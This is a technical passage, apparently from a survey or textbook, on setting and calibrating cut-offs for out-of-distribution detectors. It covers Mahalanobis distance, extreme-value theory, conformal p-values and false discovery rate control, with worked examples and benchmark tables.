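A classifier represents each picture as a vector z of features, typically the 512 to 2,048 numbers that feed its last layer. The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the mean μ_c of class c is

m_c(x) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features rise and fall together. The detector's score is the smallest m_c(x), the distance to the nearest class.

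With one feature, m is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the first has an m of 4.2 and the second an m of 80, because features this strongly correlated are almost never that far from their means in opposite directions.

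If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with known mean and covariance, m follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features. This is the distribution of a sum of d squared draws from a standard bell curve. To get a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer can look up the value that 5% of the distribution exceeds and use it as the cut-off. For two features, the cut-off is 5.99, which accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2). *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this textbook rule to the features of game-playing agents.

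For 512 features, the cut-off is about 566. The average distance is 512 and the standard deviation is only 32, because distances concentrate in high dimensions, as they did for the Gaussian in the previous section. The cut-off is about 11% above the average, so any error that inflates the distances by 11% will push half of all ordinary inputs over it.

### Estimating the covariance

Developers have to estimate the covariance of a network's features from training data. The matrix for 512 features contains 131,328 separate values, and some directions will by chance show too little spread in the sample. Inverting the matrix gives those directions too much weight in the distance calculation. New inputs vary more in those directions than the sample did, so their calculated distances are too large.

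For Gaussian features, the average squared distance of a fresh in-distribution input to its own class is

d · ν/(ν − d − 1) · (1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of examples in the class and ν is the number of examples used for the covariance minus the number of class means estimated from them. With 512 features and 5,000 examples of one class, ν is 4,999 and the average is about 571, already above the cut-off of 566. Pooling 50,000 examples from ten classes into one shared covariance matrix brings the average down to about 517.

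| Features | Covariance from | Chi-square cut-off for 5% | Average for fresh inputs | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | known exactly | 566 | 512 | 5% |
| 512 | 50,000 examples, ten classes | 566 | 517 | 7% |
| 512 | 5,000 examples, one class | 566 | 571 | 54% |
| 2,048 | 50,000 examples, ten classes | 2,154 | 2,136 | 39% |
| 2,048 | 5,000 examples, one class | 2,154 | 3,471 | nearly 100% |

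A developer could easily overlook this problem, because it shows up only in data that wasn't used to compute the covariance matrix. If the matrix comes from one class, the training examples' average distance from the mean is exactly 512, whatever their distribution, because the matrix was computed from those same examples.

If the features are Gaussian and the mean and covariance are estimates, m exactly follows a rescaled F distribution. For 512 features and 5,000 examples, this puts the 5% cut-off at about 634. The corrected cut-off restores the false-alarm rate, but the random errors in the covariance matrix remain and make outliers harder to separate.

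### How far away an outlier has to be

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) examined this loss in simulations with 2,000 independent Gaussian features, about as many as a ResNet-101 classifier produces. They concluded that outliers stand out only beyond a Mahalanobis distance (the square root of m) of 62 with 5,000 training examples, and 50 with 20,000. These results agree well with the formula above, which gives typical distances of 57.7 and 47.1 for fresh in-distribution inputs, compared with 44.7 if the covariance were known. Both 62 and 50 are near the upper end of the range expected around those typical distances.

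They then shifted the outliers' mean by 8 standard deviations and found that the detector could hardly separate them from ordinary inputs with 5,000 training examples. With 50,000, Welch's t statistic, their measure of separation, rose from 39 to 154. The increase overstates the benefit of the extra training data, because the statistic also grows with the number of test points, which had increased tenfold too. If the distances are roughly normal, the two values correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%. Even with unlimited training data, and so a perfectly known covariance, the AUROC would be only about 76%. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of features, because a shift of 8 adds only 64 to a squared distance that averages 2,000 and has a standard deviation of 63. Outliers shifted by 32 were easy to detect at any sample size.

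Maciejewski and colleagues also tested real features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. They compared covariances estimated for each class, a covariance pooled over all classes, each feature's variance without correlations, unscaled distance, and the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF checks whether an input's surroundings are emptier than its neighbours'. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, converted from their detection rates.

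| Trained on | Outliers | Per-class covariance | Pooled covariance | Variances only | Plain distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0 | 0 | 54 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59 | 46 | 86 | 45 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 62 | 76 | 64 | 58 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81 | 71 | 63 | 88 | 76 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 85 | 86 |

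The paper concludes that no method is consistently best. Plain distance beat every version that used a covariance or variances on the most similar outliers, in the comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pooling helped with house numbers but made the CIFAR-10 model worse at detecting CIFAR-100 pictures, so a more stable estimate does not always describe the data better.

One reason may be that classes differ in how their features vary. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) found that class covariances differ by more than sampling error can explain, and proposes giving each class its own covariance, estimated partly from the other classes' data. Estimating each covariance from its own class alone is risky when classes are small. In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021), a Mahalanobis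 detector did much worse without a shared covariance on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training pictures per class.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α · v · I

Here v is the average variance of the features and I is the identity matrix, so the second term treats all directions alike. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses shrinkage for text classifiers with few examples per class, including a version by Ledoit and Wolf that calculates α from the data. *ReMaD* (2026) instead discards the least variable directions, with a truncation ratio of 0.95. Either change alters the distribution of m, so the chi-square table no longer applies. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions* (2025) derives a replacement cut-off for a closely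 related test, with a false-alarm rate that approaches its target as the numbers of features and examples grow together.

### Features that aren't Gaussian

These corrections still assume Gaussian features, but real features can't be exactly Gaussian. Many networks, for instance, replace negative feature values with zero in their final layers, whereas a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values.

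Departures from the fitted model that are too small to notice in any one feature can make a cut-off based on hundreds of features badly wrong. Suppose 512 features are perfectly Gaussian with a known covariance, except that a random factor with a standard deviation of 5% stretches or shrinks each picture's whole deviation from its class mean. Each feature still looks almost perfectly Gaussian. Independent variations in the features largely cancel out in the sum, but a common factor doesn't, so the false-alarm rate at a cut-off of 566 rises from 5% to about 19%.

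Training causes a further mismatch. Maciejewski and colleagues measured how much farther test pictures lie from their class mean than training pictures do. For the CIFAR-10 network, the t statistic averaged 40 with per-class covariances, about 9 with a pooled covariance, and about 9 with plain distance, which uses no covariance. This suggests that the network itself places training pictures closer to the class means than new ones, and a formula about sample size doesn't correct for that.

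Most users therefore keep the Mahalanobis distance as a score and ignore the chi-square table. A medical-imaging study, *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), describes its threshold as "chosen empirically". According to Kim and Yoon's *MahaVar* (2026), the usual cut-off is data-driven and accepts 95% of in-distribution validation data.

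### Two scores instead of hundreds of features

The chi-square rule works much better in two dimensions. With two Gaussian features and only 100 examples, the cut-off of 5.99 gives a false-alarm rate of 5.8% instead of the intended 5%. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) takes advantage of this with a detector called GROOD, which reduces each picture to two numbers before fitting a Gaussian.

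GROOD starts from the features of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. For each class it calculates two scores, both higher for more typical pictures. One is the logit from a linear classifier trained on the CLIP features. The other is 1/(1 + d), where d is the Euclidean distance to the class mean. Vojíř and colleagues found that the linear classifier is usually better at detecting new classes in the same style of picture, while distance is better when the style changes too. They model the pair of scores for each class as a two-dimensional Gaussian.

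They set the cut-off with the Neyman–Pearson approach, which fixes one error rate and minimises the other:

minimise Pr(accept, given OOD), subject to Pr(reject, given in-distribution) ≤ ε

The best rule compares two densities and accepts a pair of scores x if

p(x, given in-distribution) / p(x, given OOD) > μ

with μ set so that the false-alarm rate is ε. The developer chooses a single ε, and the method converts it into a cut-off that rejects the same share of every class. A single cut-off on the logit doesn't do this. When Vojíř and colleagues applied one to CIFAR-10, its false-alarm rate differed considerably between classes.

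The denominator requires a distribution for the outliers, which is unknown. With a uniform distribution, the detector would reject pictures with unusually high scores as readily as those with low ones. Vojíř and colleagues instead assume a very broad Gaussian centred on zero, because they expect outliers to score low on both measures, and set its width by experiment. If that assumption is wrong, the detector misses more outliers, but the false-alarm rate doesn't change, because μ is set to meet the target under the in-distribution Gaussian. That Gaussian is also an approximation, and it would fail for a class made up of several distinct clusters.

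With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, GROOD's FPR95 was 1% or less for six of eight outlier sets, 11% for Tiny ImageNet and 13% for CIFAR-100. Much of this performance comes from CLIP's features. Over a range of tests with new classes and new styles, the linear classifier and the distance score, each used alone with CLIP, had an average FPR95 below 9%. With features from a network trained on ImageNet, the average was 21% for the linear classifier and 69% for the distance score.

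The failures also come from CLIP's features. When Vojíř and colleagues trained on six digits from the house-number collection and used the other four as outliers, their method's AUROC was 76%, compared with 97% for the best earlier method. They attribute this to neighbouring digits visible in the same pictures, which CLIP also responds to. On the harder of two tests with unfamiliar aircraft variants, the AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing. Two-dimensional scores make the false-alarm rate easier to control, but they can't separate outliers from normal inputs if the features don't differ.

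### A score without a tuned weight

Kim and Yoon keep the Mahalanobis distance but add information about the other classes. They noticed that an in-distribution picture tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an outlier is fairly far from all of them. With four classes, for example, an in-distribution picture might have squared distances of 10, 100, 100 and 100, which have a variance of 1,519, while an outlier might have squared distances of 60, 100, 100 and 100, which have a variance of 300.

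MahaVar subtracts a multiple α of this variance from the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon write this with the signs reversed, because their score is higher for in-distribution inputs. They choose α on a validation set that includes outliers, and the best value was 0.05, 0.07 or 0.1, depending on the network. They acknowledge that having such outliers is "a strong assumption that rarely holds in deployment".

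They therefore also tried a ratio with no α. With higher values meaning more unusual, it is

s(x) = (distance to the nearest class) / (variance of the distances to all classes)

The ordinary picture in the example scores 0.007 and the outlier scores 0.2. The table shows AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with average FPR95 in the last row. Mahalanobis++, the baseline, scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances.

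| Outliers | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar, tuned α | Ratio, no α |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 66.3 | 68.7 | 70.6 |
| NINCO | 83.1 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| iNaturalist | 95.1 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| Textures | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Average | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Average FPR95 | 45.1 | 41.3 | 40.0 |

The ratio is useful because it has the best averages without needing a setting tuned on outliers, though it is worse than the tuned version on three of the five sets. Kim and Yoon tested it on only this network, and warn that it may become unstable when the nearest distance approaches zero.

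The ratio has no known distribution like the chi-square, so the developer has to set its cut-off from in-distribution scores. The cut-off won't carry over to another network either, because doubling every distance halves the ratio.

### Modelling only the largest scores

A cut-off depends only on the upper end of the score distribution, so a model that fits the bulk of the scores badly might still be good enough. Extreme-value theory provides models for the upper end alone. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953, after which statisticians had to work out how high a dike must be for waves to overtop it only very rarely. This required estimating the probability of waves higher than any on record.

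The theory says that, under fairly weak conditions, the largest values of very different distributions follow one family of curves. In 2015, Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used this in OpenMax, an early detector of unknown classes:

1. For each class, average the network's outputs over the training pictures it classifies correctly.
2. Measure each of those pictures' distance from the average.
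3. Fit a Weibull curve, one of the extreme-value family, to the 20 largest distances.
4. For a new picture, use the curves of its ten highest-scoring classes to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier for each class.
5. Move a corresponding part of each class's output to an extra class, "unknown", and convert the results to probabilities.
6. Reject the picture if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a cut-off ε.

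OpenMax's extra class requires no retraining, unlike the "none of the above" class discussed earlier. On a test with 50,000 ImageNet images, 15,000 images of unfamiliar classes and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool a network, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best cut-off on the ordinary highest probability.

Bendale and Boult still had to tune their method after fitting the Weibull curves. They considered rejecting inputs directly at a fixed outlier probability, but found this cut-off hard to calibrate because "it depends on the unknown unknowns". They suggest searching on training pictures and sample outliers to choose the number of distances to fit, the number of classes to adjust, and ε. Fitting more than 20 distances caught more outliers but rejected too many pictures of known classes. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) simplified the method in *MetaMax* by fitting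 Weibull curves directly to the network's outputs, without class averages or distances, and report better results than OpenMax.

### A cut-off for one false alarm in 10,000

Siffer and colleagues use extreme-value theory to calculate a cut-off for a chosen false-alarm rate q. Their method, peaks over threshold, begins with a moderately high level t, such as the 98% point of n observed scores. For a score that exceeds t, the chance of exceeding it by more than y is approximately

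(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ measures how far scores typically go beyond t, and the shape γ determines how quickly the tail decays. A positive γ means a heavy tail with occasional very large scores. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential tail. A negative γ means no score can exceed a fixed maximum.

If N of the n scores exceed t, the chance of a score above z is N/n times this expression with y = z − t. Setting the result equal to q and solving for z gives the cut-off:

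z = t + (σ/γ) · [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

Suppose a developer has 5,000 in-distribution scores and can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 inputs. A sample of that size has, on average, only 0.5 scores above the right cut-off, so the cut-off can't be read directly from the sample. Suppose also that the 98% point is 10, which leaves 100 scores above it, and that the fit gives a σ of 1. With q = 0.0001, n = 5,000 and N = 100, qn/N is 0.005. If γ is zero, the cut-off is 10 + ln 200, or about 15.3.

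The table shows the cut-off for each estimate of γ, with σ fixed at 1, and the resulting false-alarm rate if the true tail is exponential.

| Estimated γ | Cut-off | Actual false alarms per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.016 |

With a fit to 100 scores, the standard error of γ is about 0.1, so the same detector could plausibly produce any of these estimates, even though the resulting false-alarm rates differ by a factor of nearly 500. In practice, a fit that overestimates γ tends to underestimate σ, which cancels part of the error. The standard error of the cut-off is then about 1, and an error of that size multiplies or divides the false-alarm rate by 2.7. Siffer and colleagues typically begin with about 1,000 observations, which leaves 20 above the 98% point and more than doubles the standard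 error.

In tests on draws from a standard bell curve with q set to 1 in 1,000, for which the correct cut-off is 3.09, the average error in the cut-off was small and shrank as more data arrived. The resulting errors in the false-alarm rate are larger in percentage terms. A cut-off 5% too low gives 1.7 false alarms per 1,000 inputs instead of 1, and one 5% too high gives 0.6.

A developer can sometimes narrow the possible values of γ in advance. For example, one minus the highest class probability can't exceed 1, so its tail can't be heavy. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) studies prediction errors, which usually have an upper limit too. It notes that standard methods often fail to give the negative γ that such a limit requires, and it derives an estimator for the negative case. In the example above, restricting γ to negative values would rule out the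 three highest cut-offs in the table.

The formula also assumes that the scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that all of them are in-distribution. Unlabelled outliers are especially harmful because they tend to have the largest scores, and the fit uses only those. In the example, five outliers among the 5,000 calibration inputs could make up a twentieth of the scores used to estimate γ. They would probably make the fitted tail too heavy and the cut-off too high, so the detector would later accept more outliers of the same kind.

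## Conformal calibration from in-distribution data alone

The chi-square and extreme-value cut-offs achieve their intended false-alarm rates only if the fitted model is right. Conformal calibration needs no model of the scores. It ranks a new input's score among the scores of a calibration set, and assumes only that an in-distribution input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Conformal calibration comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed to attach reliable error rates to the output of any predictor.

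### The conformal p-value

The developer scores n calibration inputs, and then computes a p-value for each new input x:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (1 + n)

A low p-value means few calibration inputs looked as unusual as x. The detector rejects x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, so the p-value is never zero.

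With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the detector rejects x when no more than 49 calibration scores equal or exceed the score of x, so the cut-off τ is the 50th highest calibration score. The data-driven recipe described earlier is almost the same. It takes the 950th of 1,000 scores sorted from lowest to highest, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 51/1,001, just over 5%. With the same 1,000 scores, the conformal rule takes the 951st, which gives 50/1,001, just under 5%.

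The proof pools the new score with the n calibration scores and counts, for each of these n + 1 scores, how many of them are at least as high, including the score itself. The new input's p-value is its score's count divided by n + 1, so the detector rejects the input if that count is at most k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

No more than k of the n + 1 scores can have a count of k or less. Suppose m of them do, and take the lowest of the m. All m scores are at least as high as this one, so its count is at least m, and m can't be more than k. If the new input is in-distribution, exchangeability makes it equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places. Therefore

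Pr(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it applies equally to a temperature reading and a picture with 3,072 values. It works for any score, provided the calibration inputs had no special part in constructing it. A network trained on the calibration pictures breaks this condition because it represents them differently from new pictures.

Conformal calibration would guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% even for a detector with a useless score, such as a random number.

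In classification, conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that should contain the true one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, used several OOD scores to build such sets for CIFAR-10, with a target coverage of 99.5%. With Mahalanobis distance, the sets contained 1.85 classes on average. With a score called Gram, they contained 9.57 of the ten classes on average, so they were reliable but gave the user almost no information.

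The guarantee is also an average over all in-distribution inputs. If a classifier has ten equally common classes, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean that the detector rejects half of one class and nothing from the other nine. A developer who wants a 5% rate for every class has to calibrate each class separately, using inputs from that class.

### What one calibration set guarantees

The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, and a developer has only one. If the 999 inputs in that set happen to look slightly too ordinary, the cut-off will be too low for every later input.

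The size of this error has a known distribution. Replace each calibration score by the share of all in-distribution inputs that score higher. If there are no ties, these shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The realised false-alarm rate is the share that belongs to the cut-off, so it is the 50th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers. In general,

realised false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

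Here the realised rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. It is between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets and above the target for nearly half.

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 extra images of house numbers from SVHN. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a cut-off with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The 53 measured rates closely followed the predicted Beta distribution.

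A developer who must guarantee a maximum rate can use a stricter cut-off. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) search for the largest k for which a value drawn from the corresponding Beta distribution is at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The table uses this method with α = 5% and δ = 10%.

| Calibration inputs | Usual cut-off | Realised rate for 95% of calibration sets | Cut-off for 90% confidence | Average rate at the stricter cut-off |
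|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th highest score | 1.7% to 10.0% | 2nd highest | 2.0% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 3.7% to 6.4% | 41st highest | 4.1% |
| 9,999 | 500th highest | 4.6% to 5.4% | 472nd highest | 4.7% |

The same calculation gives a tighter bound than the one Bomatter and colleagues proved for SITN. With a 5% target and 5,000 calibration pictures, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 20%. SITN sets its final cut-off on half of those pictures. With a conformal cut-off set on 2,500 pictures, the Beta distribution gives a bound of about 5.7% at the same confidence.

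Very low false-alarm targets need large calibration sets. With n calibration inputs, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than 999 of them can never reject anything at a target of 0.1%.

### Corrections that hold at every cut-off

The guarantee for the stricter cut-off in the table holds only for one target false-alarm rate chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who looks at several cut-offs before choosing, or a researcher who computes an AUROC, which uses every cut-off. To cover these cases, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) corrects the estimated false-alarm rate at every cut-off. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the true rate is no higher than the corrected one at all cut-offs simultaneously.

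They offer four corrections, called Simes, DKWM, Asymptotic and Monte Carlo. DKWM takes its name from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality. In its one-sided form, this guarantees with probability 1 − δ that no estimated rate is too low by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 999 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. This hardly matters for a rate of 40%, but to be sure of a rate below 5%, a developer would need a cut-off whose estimated rate is 1.6%. At a single cut-off chosen in advance, the stricter rule above gives up less than one point on average. The Simes and Monte Carlo corrections also hold for calibration sets of any size, whereas the Asymptotic correction holds only in the limit of very large sets. Novello and colleagues found Monte Carlo the tightest of the corrections that hold at any size.

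The correction was applied with δ = 1% to 18 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The conformal AUROC is the area under the ROC curve when the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis is replaced with its corrected value. It was between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points below the ordinary AUROC. For example, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector KNN on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.7% to 89.7% against outliers similar to the CIFAR-10 images.

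Novello and colleagues point out that a correction of this size is large in a field where the best method often leads by a fraction of a point. On CIFAR-100, six detectors have AUROCs between 80.2% and 81.1% against similar outliers, and the correction lowers each by about 1.5 points without changing their order. Because all the detectors face the same test images, an unlucky sample can inflate all their scores at once, so the correction is little help in judging whether one detector is better than another. It is more useful to someone who has to certify a single detector. Novello and colleagues claim only that the corrected figures are very unlikely to understate the false-alarm rate, not that they are closer to the truth.

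The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection data sets, because many of its test sets are much smaller.

### Combining several scores

Different scores detect different outliers. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed Mahalanobis distances at five layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The distances at layers 2, 3 and 5 helped detect scenes and ImageNet objects but not house numbers, for which the distance at layer 4 was more useful.

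Adding the scores together can hide an outlier. Suppose two independent scores follow standard bell curves for in-distribution inputs, and a certain kind of outlier raises the average of one score by 1 and lowers that of the other by 1. The sum then has the same distribution for outliers and in-distribution inputs, so no cut-off on it is better than chance. (If the outliers raised both scores by 1, the sum would work better than testing each score separately.)

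Magesh and colleagues convert each of K scores to a conformal p-value, which puts them all on the same scale, and sort the p-values from lowest to highest. They reject the input if, for any i from 1 to K,

i-th lowest p-value ≤ αi / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum in C allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. With 11 scores and ε = 1, C is about 6. At a target of 10%, a single unusual score is enough for rejection only if its p-value is at most 0.0015, but if all 11 scores are unusual, p-values up to 0.0166 are low enough.

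The table shows the range of detection rates (%) across four outlier sets, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The Gram score measures unusual correlations between activations, and the energy score is computed from the classifier's outputs.

| Score | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8–91.0 | 82.8–93.0 |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0 | 80.0–90.0 |
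| Energy | 73.2–81.2 | 42.4–96.9 |
| All combined | 97.0–98.0 | 94.6–97.8 |

The combination is valuable mainly because it performs much better in the worst case. But adding more scores doesn't always help. On the DenseNet, Mahalanobis and energy together caught 98.1% of ImageNet pictures, and adding Gram lowered this to 97.2%.

Magesh and colleagues prove that if the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate conditional on that set is at most the target α with probability 1 − δ. The required size grows quickly with the number of scores. With 11 scores, ε = 1, α = 10% and δ = 10%, their condition requires about 10,600 calibration images, but they used 5,000. They also took these images from the training set, which breaks exchangeability if the pretrained networks had learned from them. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed below the target in every setting, sometimes well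 below it.

A simpler way to get the guarantee is to combine the scores into a single number and calibrate that number on fresh in-distribution data. This works for any combining rule, even if the original scores are dependent, so C is unnecessary. Reehorst and Schniter use this method, which lets them choose the combining rule purely for how well it detects outliers.

They compared several rules on a detector with 24 scores, again with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which ranks inputs in the same way as the method of Magesh and colleagues, had an average AUROC of 95.6%. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, had 96.7%. Their own rule had 96.8%. It converts p-values to positions on a bell curve and counts clearly unusual scores by their squares, with ordinary-looking scores offsetting them only slightly. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule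 can reject an input because of one extreme score, while the other two combine moderate evidence from many scores. They set the cut-offs on the test images themselves, so their experiments don't test the false-alarm guarantee.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

When outliers are rare, more than 98% of alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A team that investigates every alarm may care more about this percentage than about the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call its average the false discovery rate:

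FDR = average of (false alarms / all alarms), counted as zero if there are no alarms

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that controls the FDR for a batch of m inputs:

1. Calculate a p-value for each input.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest i for which the i-th lowest p-value is at most αi/m.
4. Reject the i inputs with the lowest p-values.

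A detector that rejects every input with a p-value of at most t produces at most about mt false alarms. If it raises i alarms in total, the false share is at most about mt/i, which step 3 keeps below α.

The cut-off adapts to the proportion of outliers in the batch, even though the developer doesn't know that proportion. Suppose α is 10% and the detector gives every outlier a very low p-value. If half of the inputs are outliers, the procedure rejects inputs with p-values up to about 0.05. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, it rejects only those with p-values up to about 0.00011.

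Such low p-values require a large calibration set. In a batch of 100,000 inputs with 100 outliers, the detector needs more than 9,000 calibration inputs to produce a p-value of 0.00011. With only 999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure rejects nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs have that p-value. Only about 200 would, because the 100 outliers would be joined by roughly 100 ordinary inputs that score above the whole calibration set by chance. The detector would therefore flag nothing, even though it ranked every outlier near the top.

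Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all come from the same calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that this is a form of positive dependence under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR. This guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets and batches. The procedure also needs a batch, since for a single input m is 1 and the rule reduces to p ≤ α.

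Ma, Zou and Liu (2024), in *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generalise the procedure and prove that their version controls the FDR at a chosen level. They report that it beats an ordinary cut-off on several OOD benchmarks. They also prove that its false-positive rate tends to zero, but this proof assumes a tailed generalised Gaussian distribution.

Detectors can use the fact that outliers often arrive in clusters. If attacks on a computer network come in bursts, a p-value of 0.01 is more suspicious during a burst than in a quiet hour. A developer could divide each p-value by a weight that is higher during bursts, but estimating the weights from the inputs under test invalidates the usual proofs. To avoid this problem, *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes pairing each test input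 with a fresh in-distribution input, called its mirror, and dividing both p-values by the same weight.

If the test input is in-distribution, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower value. The pairs in which the mirror is lower therefore show how many false alarms to expect. For a cut-off t, the estimated false share is

(1 + pairs where the mirror is lower and at most t) / (pairs where the test input is lower and at most t)

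The method takes the largest t that keeps the estimated false discovery rate (FDR) at or below α, and flags the test inputs counted in the estimate's denominator. Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most α for any sample size, provided that swapping the two members of a pair wouldn't change the weights. With a 5% target, the method flags either no inputs or at least 20, because the estimate for n flagged inputs is never below 1/n. It therefore suits large batches with many outliers.

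Sun and colleagues tested the method on recorded network traffic with 80 measurements per connection. Each batch contained 1,000 attacks, and the weights depended on the hour of day. Weighting by hour detected more attacks at a 5% target, especially when attacks were a smaller share of traffic. The mirrors use a lot of clean data, though. For a batch with 25,000 harmless connections, they took 26,000 of the 30,000 clean connections available, leaving 2,000 to train the score and 2,000 for calibration. The clean and test connections were drawn at random from the same recordings, so exchangeability held by design. Live traffic can drift away from the calibration data, a problem covered in a later section.

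In simulations with 5, 10 and 200 dimensions, every method kept the false discovery rate below 5%, but the score that detected the most outliers varied with the number of dimensions. Scores based on kernel density estimation, which estimates a density from nearby data points, were best in five dimensions and clearly worse than the alternatives in 200.

### Calibrating a robot on whole trajectories

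*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses conformal calibration in a safety filter for robots that work from camera images. The filter uses a neural network called a world model to predict the results of the robot's actions, and it overrides any action predicted to end in failure. These predictions can be badly wrong in situations absent from the world model's training data. In one simulation, the world model predicted that a car would drive into an unfamiliar danger zone and then immediately reappear somewhere safe.

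To detect such errors, Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next state and used the networks' disagreement as the score. The filter treats any step that scores above the cut-off as a failure to avoid.

Consecutive steps of one trajectory depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable with the steps of a new trajectory. Whole trajectories can be. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate in two stages:

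1. For each of N calibration trajectories, find the score that only a share a of its steps exceed.
2. Sort these N values from lowest to highest and take number (1 − b)(N + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.

By the same argument as before, with probability at least 1 − b, a new in-distribution trajectory has at most a fraction a of its steps above the cut-off. Suppose N is 99, a is 5% and b is 10%. The cut-off is then the 90th smallest of the 99 values, and a new trajectory has at least a 90% chance of having at most 5% of its steps flagged. Otherwise, any number of its steps could be flagged, so the expected share of flagged steps could be as high as 14.5%. If each trajectory has 200 steps, the developer has collected 19,800 steps, but the sample size for the guarantee is still 99.

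Seo and colleagues tested the cut-off on a simulated car that had to stay out of regions it had never entered in training. They trained the world model on 1,000 safe trajectories, then raised and lowered the calibrated cut-off.

| Cut-off | Safe states recognised as safe | Unsafe states recognised as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
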